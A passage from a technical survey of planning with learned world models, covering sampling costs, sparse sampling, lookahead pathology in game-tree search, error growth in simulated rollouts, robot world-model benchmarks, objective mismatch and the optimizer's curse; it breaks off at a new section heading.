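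Sampling takes much less computation if good plans are reasonably common. If one random plan in a thousand is good enough, the chance that n random plans include at least one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which reaches 95% at about 3,000 plans. More generally, if the share of good plans is p, the planner needs about 3/p samples for a 95% chance of finding one, however many plans exist. But the share usually falls as plans get longer. If half the actions at each step are acceptable, only about one twenty-step plan in a million is good, so the planner needs about 3 million samples.

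Once the sample contains a good plan, the planner still has to score it above the others, which takes several rollouts per plan when outcomes are random.

### Sparse sampling

In a random environment, a single action can lead to a huge number of next states, and an exact planner would have to consider them all. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, proved that a random sample is enough. Their planner needs only a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a random next state and a reward:

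1. From the current state, simulate each of the k actions C times.
2. Do the same from every resulting state, and so on to a depth of H steps.
3. Value the states at the bottom at zero and work upwards. An action is worth its reward plus γ times the average value of the C states it led to, and a state is worth as much as its best action.
4. Execute the best action at the root.

Because step 3 picks the best action at every state, the copies need no separate continuation policy. But this requires a tree with (kC)^H states in its bottom layer. With two actions and ten samples of each, that is 3.2 million states at a depth of five and about ten trillion at a depth of ten.

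The theorem guarantees that for any error ε, some choice of H and C brings the agent's expected return within ε of the best possible, from every state. H and C depend on ε, the discount factor, the largest reward and the number of actions, but not on the number of states, which can be infinite. A small sample can give a good estimate of an action's average value even if it gives a poor picture of where the action leads, much as a poll of a thousand voters is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one.

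The settings that the theorem prescribes are too large to use in practice. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, when no policy can earn more than 10, the formulas give H = 79 and a C of about 55 billion, so the tree has more than 10⁸⁰⁰ states. The number is this large partly because the proof uses loose bounds, but Kearns and colleagues also show that exponential growth with the horizon is unavoidable without further assumptions about the problem. *Graph Sparse Sampling* (2026) is a recent attempt to avoid this growth when states and actions are continuous.

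Practical planners make further assumptions. Those that rely on a good proposal assume that a person or a trained policy can roughly locate the good plans, and those that use a terminal value assume that a network can estimate the distant future without simulating it.

### Copies, steps and decisions per second

The number of steps a planner simulates each second is roughly copies × horizon × rounds of refinement × decisions per second. If a simulator runs a million steps per second and a robot makes 20 decisions per second, each decision gets 50,000 simulated steps. In a single round, that is enough for 5,000 copies of 10 steps or 500 copies of 100 steps. Replanning half as often would double the number of copies in either case, but the robot would act on old information for twice as long.

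On a graphics processor, simulating more copies often adds less time than simulating more steps, because thousands of copies can run in parallel, while the steps of a rollout, like rounds of refinement, must run one after another. Most of the physics-simulator planners that Garrett and colleagues timed took 19 to 31 milliseconds per decision, but DIAL-MPC, which runs five rounds of refinement, took 94 to 110 milliseconds and did no better overall.

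Large video models are far slower. In the robot-arm tests by Assran and colleagues, the video model Cosmos took 0.3 seconds per one-step rollout, versus about 2 milliseconds for V-JEPA 2-AC. Planning with Cosmos took 4 minutes per action, so picking up a cup and putting it down would take more than an hour. Such a planner can work only when the scene stays the same while it computes, as with a cup on a table.

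In *Cosmos Policy* (2026), researchers at NVIDIA and Stanford trained a smaller video model to propose actions, predict the resulting images and estimate their value. Choosing the best of eight proposals took 4.9 seconds on eight high-end graphics processors. Each proposal is a whole sequence of movements, so the robot doesn't have to plan before every movement. On two difficult real-robot tasks, planning raised the average completion rate by 12.5 percent.

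Training can also replace much of the search. In *WA-JEPA* (2026), a network proposes a single plan and refines it in four stages, evaluating the world model four times, instead of generating a population of candidates. This takes about 32 milliseconds and 2% to 6% of the arithmetic of a cross-entropy planner built on the LeWM world model. It succeeded in 96% of block-pushing trials and 100% of trials on two other tasks. *LeWAM* (2026) also trains the world model and the actions together. On a puzzle task, it took 16 milliseconds per plan, compared with 731 for LeWM with the cross-entropy method.

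| Planner | What it simulates with | Time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *LeWAM*, puzzle task | Latent model | 16 ms |
| Most planners in Garrett and colleagues | Physics simulator | 19–31 ms |
| *WA-JEPA* | Latent model | 32 ms |
| LeWM with the cross-entropy method, puzzle task | Latent model | 731 ms |
| *Cosmos Policy*, best of eight | Video model | 4.9 s |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Latent model | 16 s |
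| Cosmos | Video model | 4 min |

The tasks and hardware differ, so only the large gaps in this table mean much.

### When the goal lies beyond the horizon

Stopping a rollout too early can spoil the ranking even if every prediction is correct, as it did for the delivery robot whose copies stopped short of the wet floor. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* measures this effect for planners that score a rollout by how close it comes to an image of the goal. The researchers trained a predictor on top of each of five visual encoders, which are networks that turn camera images into latent states. Their main tests used Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer or pressing a button.

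One test checks whether the model can tell an expert's actions from random ones:

1. Pick a moment in a successful demonstration and take the expert's next five steps.
2. Draw 100 random five-step alternatives.
3. Predict the outcome of all 101 sequences with the model.
4. Score each sequence by the smallest distance between any of its predicted states and the state the expert reached L steps later.
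5. Count the random sequences that score better than the expert's.

By chance, half of them would. The researchers define the *plannable range* as the largest tested L at which, on average, no more than 10% do. It was ten steps for two of the encoders, including V-JEPA 2.1, and five for the other three. The tasks took the expert 16 to 53 steps, so even the best models could rank actions reliably only for targets about a third of the way through a typical task. In recordings of a real robot, the range was zero to five recorded steps, though those steps are a different length. The 10% threshold is arbitrary, but every range was still at most twenty steps with a 20% threshold.

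A predictor 81 times larger made better predictions, but the range stayed at ten steps. Training the predictor on its own outputs over five steps, instead of on single steps, raised V-JEPA 2.1's range from five steps to ten, and training over twenty steps added nothing. Longer rollouts helped. With the target twenty steps ahead, five-step rollouts ranked about 33% of the random sequences above the expert's, while twenty-step rollouts ranked none above it. For closing a drawer, the short rollouts ranked the expert's sequence below most of the random ones, so a planner using them would have done worse than one that chose at random.

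However, random sequences are easy to beat. With twenty-step rollouts, 13% to 35% of slightly altered versions of the expert's actions still beat the originals, depending on the encoder.

The researchers then replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, so that every prediction was exact, and scored rollouts by the true positions of the hand and the objects. With five-step rollouts, the robot succeeded in 92% of episodes when the target was five steps ahead and in 41% when it was twenty steps ahead, compared with 76% and 40% using the learned model. Exact prediction therefore helped considerably with near targets but hardly at all with distant ones, although the two planners also measured distance differently. Distant targets remained hard because the score rewards only getting closer to the target. A hand that has to go round an object before grasping it must first move away, and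 a five-step rollout ends before the hand gets closer again.

The table shows how often the robot completed the sixteen tasks with V-JEPA 2.1, over 320 episodes per row. The planner without feedback receives only the first image and then plans from its own predictions. The others observe the result of every step and replan.

| Planner | Simulated steps per decision | Success |
| --- | --- | --- |
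| No feedback, 5-step rollouts | 1,500 | 23% |
| No feedback, 30-step rollouts | 9,000 | 36% |
| Replanning, 5-step rollouts | 1,500 | 30% |
| Replanning, 30-step rollouts, 17 candidates | 1,530 | 47% |
| Replanning, 30-step rollouts, 100 candidates | 9,000 | 52% |
| Replanning, 5-step rollouts, subgoals 5 steps ahead | 1,500 | 76% |

For the same amount of simulation, a few long rollouts work better than many short ones. Increasing the number of long candidates from 17 to 100 added only five points, and the short-rollout planner failed every time on three tasks, even with ten times as many candidates. But a planner can have too few candidates. In a separate test on eight tasks, cutting them from 100 to 25 to allow longer rollouts lowered success at opening a drawer from 100% to 75%, even though the average over the eight tasks rose.

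With the same number of candidates, replanning added 16 points when rollouts were long but only 7 when they were short, because a fresh observation doesn't bring the goal within a short rollout's horizon.

The subgoals help most, but they come from an expert's demonstration of the same episode, so the planner already has much of the solution. The model also matters, because an untrained predictor given the same kind of subgoals in an earlier test succeeded in only 0.8% of episodes. Subgoals also reduce the need for frequent observation. On four variants of familiar tasks, the planner succeeded more than 90% of the time with up to ten steps between observations, but failed with twenty-five.

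*LeWAM* reports the same decline with distance. On block pushing, LeWM with the cross-entropy method succeeded 69% of the time when the goal was 25 steps away, 12% at 50 steps and 3% at 100. LeWAM's own success rate fell from 95% to 43%.

A planner can also use the model to choose among the proposals of a trained policy. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* tests this with π₀, a policy that turns images and written instructions into movements. π₀ proposed eight action sequences at a time, and the planner chose the one predicted to come closest to the next subgoal. Success rose from 65% to 77%, and no task got worse. On seven tasks where the policy had room to improve, choosing with the model gave 82% of the gain from choosing with the exact simulator, and using more than sixteen proposals didn't help further. On variants of familiar tasks, choosing among proposals raised success from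 25% to 49%, while the cross-entropy planner reached 99% with subgoals of the same kind, so the policy's proposals were evidently the limit. On entirely new tasks, neither method got above 10%.

### When searching deeper makes the choice worse

In the cases so far, extra simulation has at worst wasted time, but it can also lead to worse decisions. In the early 1980s, Beal, Nau and Pearl found this in *minimax* search, the fixed-depth method that Shannon proposed for chess. In some artificial games whose final positions were randomly assigned as wins or losses, searching deeper led to worse moves. This is called *lookahead pathology*.

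The cause is the way errors combine. Suppose every position offers two moves, and a scoring formula misjudges 10% of positions at random. In a lost position, both moves lose. A search that looks one move ahead judges the position correctly only if it scores both resulting positions correctly, so its error rate is 1 − 0.9² = 19%. If each won position has exactly one winning move, the error rate rises from the formula's 10% to about 17% when the search looks two moves ahead, 27% at four and more than a third at six. But if every move from a won position keeps the win, the error rate falls to 4% or less at two moves and 0.5% or less at four. Searching deeper therefore increases errors when a single move usually changes the result, and reduces them when neighbouring positions tend to have the same result.

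Nguyen and Ramanujan asked whether Monte Carlo tree search has the same weakness. They invented *critical win-loss games*, which a program builds from the top down:

- If the player to move is losing, every move leads to another lost position.
- If the player to move is winning, one move, picked at random, keeps the win. Each of the others throws it away with a fixed probability, the *critical rate*.

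At a critical rate of 0 no move is a mistake, and at 1 every move but one is a blunder. The rate is the same for both players, so neither has an advantage. The program generates only the positions the search visits, so the games can be enormous.

Their theorem concerns UCT, the usual rule for choosing which branch to simulate next, in games with a critical rate of 1. If the search has a budget of N positions and its exploration constant satisfies

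c ≥ √(N³ / (2 ln N))

then UCT exhibits lookahead pathology, even if it evaluates every position perfectly. With such a large constant, the bonus for rarely tried moves outweighs any difference in results, so the search fills in the tree layer by layer. With two moves per position, all the positions one step below the right move are won for the player who is searching, compared with half of those below the wrong move. The gap halves at each further step, and after ten steps it is less than 0.1 percentage points. UCT averages over the whole tree, and most of the tree is in its lowest layers. The two moves therefore look almost equal, and the choice can depend on which of the lowest positions the search happened to reach.

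For a budget of 1,000 positions, the theorem requires a constant of about 8,500, but programs typically use values near 1, so the experiments matter more in practice. Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games for each setting, most of them 50 moves deep, and ran UCT with 10 to 100,000 simulations. For realism, they drew the evaluations from the scores that the chess program Stockfish gives to won and lost positions. At a critical rate of 1, more search led to worse decisions for every exploration constant, number of moves per position and type of evaluation they tried. The harm at 0.9 appeared mainly when there were many moves per position and the search explored widely, and it had almost vanished at 0.5. Minimax showed similar harm, especially at rates of 0.7 and above.

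They also measured critical rates in chess, treating a 20-move-deep Stockfish search (counting each side's moves separately) as the truth. Between 40% and 50% of the positions had a critical rate above 0.9, which suggests that much of chess resembles the games in which UCT fails. But the artificial games have a single critical rate throughout, while chess positions vary widely, and later in the game most have a rate either below 0.1 or above 0.9.

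### Traps, and the worst case for UCT

A search can also miss a *shallow trap*, a position in which the opponent has a short forced win. Nguyen and Ramanujan recount a 2010 argument by Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman that UCT tends to misjudge these positions, which are common in chess.

Suppose a move allows the opponent to win with two specific moves, and each side has 30 moves to choose from at every turn. An exhaustive search of the next three moves (the opponent's, the player's and the opponent's again) covers 27,000 positions and cannot miss the win. In random games, the opponent plays both winning moves about once in 900 games, which barely changes the move's average. UCT does better than random simulation because it returns to replies that have done well, but the move's average begins to fall only after UCT has found the winning reply and its follow-up.

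The worst case is much slower than this. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) constructs a path with D junctions. If D is 10, leaving the path at the first junction earns 0.9, leaving at the second earns 0.8, and so on down to 0, but staying on it to the end earns 1. Because the reward for leaving falls steadily along the only route to the best reward, UCT spends almost all its time on the early exits.

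In n visits, UCT tries an action that looks inferior only about ln n times. The visits it needs to get m copies past a junction therefore grow exponentially with m, and the same is true at the junction before. Coquelin and Munos concluded that UCT's *regret*, the total reward it misses by choosing badly, can grow at least as fast as e^(e^D), where D is the number of junctions. For ten junctions, e^(e^D) has more than 9,000 digits. They proposed changing the rule to explore more.

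Orseau and Munos (2024) corrected an oversight in the original proofs and extended the result to the search used in AlphaGo and AlphaZero. That search's exploration bonus shrinks more slowly, so an inferior-looking action gets about √n of n visits, and getting m copies past a junction takes about m² visits. With D junctions, the repeated squaring still gives a regret of roughly 2^(2^D), or about 10³⁰⁸ for ten junctions.

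In this example, more simulation would eventually find the best path, but no computer could run for long enough, whereas in a game with pathology, extra simulation makes the current choice worse. The remedies also conflict, because more exploration helps a search escape a misleading path but makes it fail in critical win-loss games. Nguyen and Ramanujan point out that the misleading path has no direct equivalent in their two-player games. A winning strategy in those games has to work against every reply, so it has many winning endings and cannot depend on one hidden position.

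### Why most real games still reward depth

Deeper search was one of the main reasons chess computers became so strong, and MuZero continued to improve at Go when given about 100 times as much time per move as in training. Pathology, where deeper search leads to worse decisions, seems to be rare in real games. Nau and colleagues explained why in a 2010 analysis, which Nguyen and Ramanujan summarize. Deeper search is most harmful when there are many moves per position, when neighbouring positions have unrelated results, and when the evaluation can take only a few different values. They found pathology in parts of chess and in some versions of the board game Kalah, but it was not widespread.

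In most real games, neighbouring positions have similar values. A player who is a queen ahead usually still wins after a slightly worse move, so a search can correct an evaluation error at one position by looking at others nearby. Earlier studies of artificial games found that giving neighbouring positions similar values was enough to remove the pathology from minimax. A deeper search also reaches more finished games and completed exchanges of pieces, which are easier to score correctly.

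How finely an evaluation grades positions may matter less than Nau and colleagues thought, since Nguyen and Ramanujan found pathology even with Stockfish's finely graded scores. Programs like AlphaZero may be somewhat better protected because a policy network concentrates their search on a few moves, unlike the layer-by-layer search in the theorem. But nobody has shown that tree search avoids pathology in every real task, and Nguyen and Ramanujan leave the question open. They recommend measuring decision quality at several search budgets before using such a planner.

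## Why do simulated futures drift away from real ones?

The further ahead a planner searches, the more it relies on predictions about the distant future, which are usually the least accurate. Chess programs avoid this problem because they simulate with the exact rules. A robot's model has to come from data or an engineer's approximation of the physics, and its rollouts can drift from reality for several reasons.

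### Where the errors come from

A model learns only from the situations in its training data. When an agent gathers its own data, its experience clusters along the routes towards its goal and leaves much of the world unexplored, as Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) point out in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Missing a single event can make planning fail. In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) trained a model on 12,000 random moves in a small grid where the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and walk to a goal. Random moves rarely reach the key, so the model never learned what picking it up does. At a pickup, it predicted a value of 0.19 for "carrying the key", below the 0.5 needed to open the door. The goal therefore looked unreachable in every rollout, and the planner never got there. The model's total error was no larger than that of other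 models whose planners succeeded 97% of the time.

Simulated futures also drift because a model usually starts each prediction from a real state in training, but from its own last prediction in a rollout. If each step has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong step within 50 is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Real errors are seldom independent, because one wrong step can lead to a state unlike any in the training data, where the next prediction is more likely to be wrong too.

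Some systems magnify small errors. If an error doubles at each step, a millimetre grows to about a metre in ten steps (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Better measurement helps little, since halving the initial error delays the growth by only one step. Other systems shrink errors. A marble dropped into a bowl ends up at the bottom wherever it started, so even a crude model predicts its final position well.

Simulated futures also drift from real ones because the agent can't see everything that affects the outcome. An opaque cup looks the same full or empty, but tipping it has very different results, and no amount of training will let a model tell the two apart from the picture. Events outside the agent's view can also change what happens, such as a person walking into the room.

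When an outcome depends on chance, a model that returns a single prediction and is trained to minimize squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a ball hits an edge and rolls 30 cm to the left or 30 cm to the right with equal probability. The model would predict that it stays in the middle, which never happens, so a robot that plans to catch it there will always miss. A model can avoid this by predicting a range of outcomes, as the one in PETS does, if the planner runs enough copies to sample that range.

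A model that was accurate when trained can also become inaccurate later, for example because a gripper wears out or someone polishes the floor. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* treats this as a basic difference between physical systems and text, which doesn't change once written. Fitting a model closely to one policy's data may do little harm while the task stays the same, but *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that it becomes a serious problem when the environment changes.

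Replanning helps most when small errors accumulate or grow. It helps much less with missing data or an opaque cup, because the next rollout starts with the same model and the same view.

### How fast the error can grow

The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, gives an upper bound on how far small one-step errors can distort a policy's value. Lobel and Parr (2024) proved the tightest possible bound in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*.

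It measures the one-step error d by *total variation*, the share of probability one would have to move to turn the model's prediction into the true distribution. If the delivery robot falls 10% of the time and its model says 1%, d is 0.09. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the *effective horizon* is h = 1/(1 − γ), so a discount factor of 0.99 gives h = 100. The largest possible return is also h. If the model has the rewards right and its one-step error never exceeds d, then the value it gives to any policy is off by at most

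h(h − 1)d / (1 + (h − 1)d)

This follows from comparing the states one policy reaches in the model and in reality. The two distributions over states start identical, and at least a fraction 1 − d of their overlap remains after each step. After t steps they still share at least (1 − d)ᵗ, and only the part that doesn't overlap can make the values differ, by at most 1 per step.

For small errors, the mismatch between the simulated and real futures at step t is at most about td, so it grows steadily with time. Doubling the horizon h doubles the number of steps and roughly doubles the average mismatch at each, so the total grows roughly with the square of h. The mismatch at each step eventually levels off because a copy that has already left the real path can't leave it again, so the mismatch can't exceed 100%. The older version of the lemma left out this limit and kept adding d at every step,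 which gives h(h − 1)d. The table compares the two versions for a one-step error of 1%.

| Effective horizon (and largest return) | Older bound | Tight bound | Tight bound as a share of the largest return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 8% |
| 20 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 16% |
| 50 | 24.5 | 16.4 | 33% |
| 100 | 99 | 49.7 | 50% |
| 500 | 2,495 | 417 | 83% |

Beyond a horizon of about 100, the older bound exceeds the largest possible return and so says nothing.

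Lobel and Parr describe a case that reaches the tight bound, which shows that the bound can't be improved. In reality, the agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. In the model, it has a chance d at each step of moving to a state that gives no reward and that it can never leave.

For a fixed horizon of H steps without discounting, the bound on the error in a score is H − (1 − (1 − d)ᴴ)/d. With 50 steps and a per-step error d of 1%, a score can be off by as much as 10.5 out of 50.

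As with errors in single scores, an agent that follows the model's best policy can lose up to twice the bound. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses the tight bound to derive a horizon within which planning is safe, in a sense it defines.)

The lemma's bound describes the worst case, in which every error reduces the reward as much as possible. Total variation also ignores how far apart two positions are. If a model predicts exactly one next state and places a cup a millimetre from where it ends up, d is 1, the same as if the cup were a metre away. The bound is then h − 1, nearly the largest possible return, although the millimetre may not matter. The lemma is therefore more useful for understanding how error grows with the horizon than for predicting how well a particular robot will plan.

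### Checking the models against real robots

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared seven video-generating models with 335 real recordings of robots or human hands picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and opening drawers. Most of the recordings last about two minutes, and about 40% of the attempts in those fail. Each model received the opening image and the full record of movements, then generated the rest of the video from these alone. Four models simulated only robots, two simulated only hands, and one simulated both.

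Every model predicted the arms much better than the objects. Cosmos 3 scored 89 out of 100 for the position of the arms and 45 for the objects over the first 30 seconds on the main test robot, the AgiBot G2. IRASim scored 79 and 29. The recorded movements largely determine where the arms go, but what happens to a piece of fruit depends on contact and grip, which the model has to predict.

Some of the resulting errors look convincing. In one example, the real gripper misses the fruit, but the generated video shows it lifting the fruit. This kind of error is particularly bad for a planner, because a plan that fails gets the score of one that works. The robot's training data already included failures, about 20% of all attempts, to make models less likely to predict that every attempt succeeds.

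Predictions also got worse over time. The table shows overall scores on the AgiBot G2. These scores combine the outcome of each attempt, the positions of arms and objects, and the image quality around them.

| Model | First 30 seconds | Whole episode (about 2 minutes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73.9 | 63.3 |
| Cosmos 3 | 54.0 | 26.6 |
| DreamDojo | 50.6 | 27.1 |
| Ctrl-World | 49.6 | 30.4 |
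| IRASim | 49.2 | 35.0 |

Cosmos 3 ranked second over 30 seconds but last over the whole episode, so a short test can pick the wrong model for long rollouts. GE-Sim 2.0 receives the robot's movements as a map aligned with the image, which may help it keep the arm in the right place. It also had an advantage on this robot because its developers had trained it on an earlier robot from the same maker. On a different robot, its lead over the next best model shrank from 20 points to 7.

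Two minutes without a new observation is a harsh test for a planner that observes the scene every few seconds, so the 30-second scores are more relevant to most of the planners described so far. Even these scores may overstate the models' accuracy. A language model scores outcomes by checking whether statements about the real scene also hold in the generated one, and some of these statements are true of any fruit that nobody touched, so a model can satisfy them without predicting the effect of an action.

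In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether world models reproduce the point at which success turns into failure. They ran trained robot policies inside seven models, where the policies chose each action from the generated images, and compared the results with those of the same policies in RoboTwin, a conventional simulator. For this test, they collected 60 pairs of scenes. The scenes in each pair differed only in an object's position, angle or size, but a policy's success rate in RoboTwin changed by at least 30 percentage points between them.

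The best model for each kind of change correctly predicted the direction of its effect on a policy's success rate 69% of the time for position, 59% for angle and 76% for size. Rerunning RoboTwin itself got the direction right 95% to 100% of the time. In one case, turning a bottle by 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of 20 points.

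The model understated the size of the change in 400 of the 420 comparisons (95%). The researchers chose pairs with large changes, which a model guessing at random would also usually understate, so this figure exaggerates the problem. Still, a planner has to tell good plans from bad ones, and these models often predict similar outcomes for both.

A model can also predict a policy's success rate fairly well but be wrong about why the policy fails. DW05, the model that best tracked differences in success between policies, had a correlation of 0.60 with RoboTwin on that measure but only 0.05 on the stage of the task at which policies failed. Two runs of RoboTwin had correlations of 0.94 and 0.90 on the same measures. One policy, when arranging blocks by size, failed to grasp the small block in 66% of runs and failed at placing a block in 16%. DreamDojo predicted 6% and 46%, which would have led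 an engineer to work on placing blocks instead of grasping them.

### When a more accurate model plans worse

Most researchers train a model to predict the next state as accurately as possible, then use it to earn as much reward as possible. Lambert and colleagues call the gap between these two aims *objective mismatch*. They trained 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 of the half-cheetah, and planned with each one. They measured accuracy by *likelihood*, the probability a model assigned to what really happened. More accurate models tended to earn more reward when accuracy was measured on data from expert performances, but there was no clear relationship when it was measured on data from the whole range of states.

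Lambert and colleagues then searched for changes to one of the cart models that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. They adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. The planned movements along an expert's run looked much the same except at one moment. The experiment shows that accuracy doesn't guarantee good control. It doesn't show that such failures are common, because ordinary training doesn't search for harmful changes. But Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) report in a survey, *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, that accuracy often fails to correlate with the quality of the chosen actions.

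One partial remedy is to give more weight in training to situations near an expert's path. This helped Lambert and colleagues when data were scarce, but it requires knowing a good path in advance. Models trained only on points very close to that path did worse, because the planner strayed into situations they had not been trained on.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose asking less of the model. To evaluate a policy, a planner repeatedly computes the expected value of

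r + γv(s′)

where r is the next reward, s′ the next state and v a function that assigns a value to each state. Two models are *value equivalent*, for a given set of policies and value functions, if they give the same answer for every combination in every state. A delivery robot's model then needn't predict the colour of passing cars. It can even be wrong about what happens next. If the real next state is worth 10 or 0 with equal probability, a model that always predicts a state worth 5 is equivalent. Averaging the ball's position was harmful because no ball is ever in the middle, but averaging values does no damage as long as the planner keeps using the same value function.

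The more policies and value functions the set includes, the fewer models qualify. In a world with 100 states and four actions, describing every transition takes 39,600 independent probabilities. If the model has to be right about ten independent value functions for every action, at most 36,000 of those probabilities remain free, and with 100 such functions only the exact model qualifies.

Training a model for accuracy can miss this opportunity. Grimm and colleagues prove that the most likely model of a given type may not be value equivalent even when another model of that type is. For instance, a small network may use so much of its capacity on the passing cars that it has too little left for the wet floor.

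MuZero trains its model to predict rewards, values and moves instead of images. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 80 MuZero agents on three tasks (balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout). They compared the rewards the models predicted for sequences of actions with the true rewards. The models were generally too inaccurate to evaluate policies, and became less accurate the more a policy differed from the one that had collected the data.

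This is a problem for planning, because any improved policy has to differ from the old one. MuZero's policy network reduces the problem by steering the search towards familiar actions, where the model is more accurate, but this also limits how much the search can improve on the network. Search still did substantially better than the policy network alone on all three tasks, though some of that benefit may come from the value network rather than the model's predictions.

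### Which errors reach the decision

Wang and colleagues used their key-and-door grid to separate the size of an error from its location. Of the twelve numbers that describe each state, six matter to the task, such as the agent's position and whether the door is open, and six don't, such as the position of a wandering distractor. The researchers took a perfect model and added noise to either group or both.

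| Model | Total error | Error on the relevant numbers | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No added noise | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
| Noise on irrelevant numbers only | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
| Noise mostly on relevant numbers | 0.152 | 0.234 | 37% |

Across 48 such models, the rank correlation between success and error in the relevant numbers was −0.98, where −1 would mean that success always fell as error rose. The correlation between success and total error was −0.32. Noise in the relevant numbers did more harm the deeper the planner searched, while noise in the other numbers did no harm at any depth.

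Which numbers are relevant depends on the task. In a second version, a previously irrelevant colour showed which of two goals was real and which was a trap. The success rate of a model with noise on that colour fell from 97% to 82%, while a model with equal noise on a number that was still irrelevant stayed at 97%.

This demonstration is clean, but its main result follows partly from the setup. The planner uses only the six relevant numbers, so noise on the others could not have affected its choices. Among seven models that learned from data, neither kind of error reliably predicted how the planners would rank. The model with the lowest relevant error succeeded only 4% of the time. It was trained without regard to the irrelevant numbers, so its rollouts soon drifted into states unlike any in its data. Averages also hide rare events like the key pickup. Wang and colleagues did not find a good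 way to estimate from data which numbers are relevant, and someone planning with camera images would need one.

*Search or Scoring?* (2026) reports similar results for larger models, in robot planners that work from images. About half of the squared prediction error was the same for every option the planner could choose in a given task. This shared error doesn't affect the planner's choice, just as adding 10 to every score doesn't change the ranking. The other half distorted the ranking. The rank correlation between predicted and real costs was typically 0.53, and it was below 0.3 in 29% of cases.

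*FF-JEPA* (2026) compares several world models on robot tasks. DINO-WM made the worst predictions on every benchmark but was second best at planning on one of them. In block pushing, the model that best represented the block performed best. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) tests three versions of LeWM on the TwoRoom navigation task. The version with the smallest one-step error was the worst planner for distant goals. Three versions are too few to establish why, since they also differed in how much of the past they used.

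Language agents show a similar pattern. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) trained agents to predict what they would observe next, using either the true observations or mismatched ones. Training on mismatched observations cut prediction accuracy by 15% to 62% but changed the share of tasks solved at the first attempt by less than three percentage points.

A better test is whether the model ranks actions correctly. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* tests this with a measure called the plannable range, which compares an expert's actions with random ones. The paper predicted that a planner would succeed at least 95% of the time on tasks with a positive range and at most 30% of the time on tasks with a range of zero. The prediction was correct for seven of eight new tasks.

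A planner's success rate can be a poor measure of how well it ranks futures. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) examines two released models on four simulated tasks. Planning often succeeded, and wider searches and replanning both helped. But in a test that executed the final candidates, the one the model scored highest succeeded about as often as one drawn at random from the same group.

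## Why does choosing the best-ranked future pick out the model's mistakes?

A planner carries out only its top-ranked plan. A plan is more likely to reach the top if the model scores it too high, and plans scored too low tend to go untried. So even if the scores are right on average across all the candidates, the top plan's score is usually too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They were writing about decision analysis, in which people rank alternatives by estimated value, just as a planner ranks its rollouts.

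### The optimizer's curse

Let plan i have a true value Vᵢ and a score Sᵢ that is right on average, and let w be the plan with the highest score. Then

E[S_w] = E[max Sᵢ] ≥ max Vᵢ ≥ E[V_w]

The highest score is always at least as high as the truly best plan's score, so on average it is at least as high as that plan's value. The top-scoring plan can't be better than the best plan, so its score is too high on average unless the truly best plan always scores highest.

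The size of the effect is easiest to calculate when all N plans are equally good and their scores have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ. The top-ranked plan is then the one with the largest error. If Φ(x) is the chance that one error is below xσ, the chance that all N errors are below xσ is Φ(x)^N, and integrating over this distribution gives the average largest error.

| Number of plans | Average error in the winner's score |
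| --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.85σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ |
| 10,000 | 3.85σ |

About 0.1% of normally distributed errors exceed 3.09 standard deviations, so a thousand plans should include about one error that large. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the general rule that the average largest error among N plans stays below √(2 ln N) standard deviations and gets closer to that limit as N grows. The largest error therefore keeps rising with the number of plans, but more and more slowly.

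Errors that all the plans share don't change the ranking, so selection doesn't pick them out. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if every score is too high by the same constant, choosing from more samples can't make the expected result worse. If half the variance of the scores' error is shared, roughly as in the robot planners that *Search or Scoring?* examined, the best of 1,000 plans gains about 2.3σ from selection (3.24 × √½) instead of 3.2σ.

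Averaging reduces error that comes from chance within the rollouts. Suppose a planner can run 10,000 rollouts, and chance gives each one's score a standard deviation of 10. If it tries 1,000 plans with ten copies each, the averages have a standard deviation of 3.2, and the top plan's average is about 10 too high. If it tries 100 plans with 100 copies each, the top plan's average is only about 2.5 too high. Averaging doesn't reduce error that comes from the model, because all copies of a plan run in the same model.

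Even a single new candidate can cause the problem if the planner adopts it only when it scores well. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyzes a similar case, in which language-model systems modify themselves and keep the changes that measure as improvements. Suppose a change makes the system worse by one standard deviation (1σ) of the measurement error. The system keeps it only if the error in its favor exceeds 1σ, which happens 16% of the time. The average error in those cases is 1.53σ, so a real loss of 1σ looks like a gain of about 0.5σ.

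### When some plans really are better

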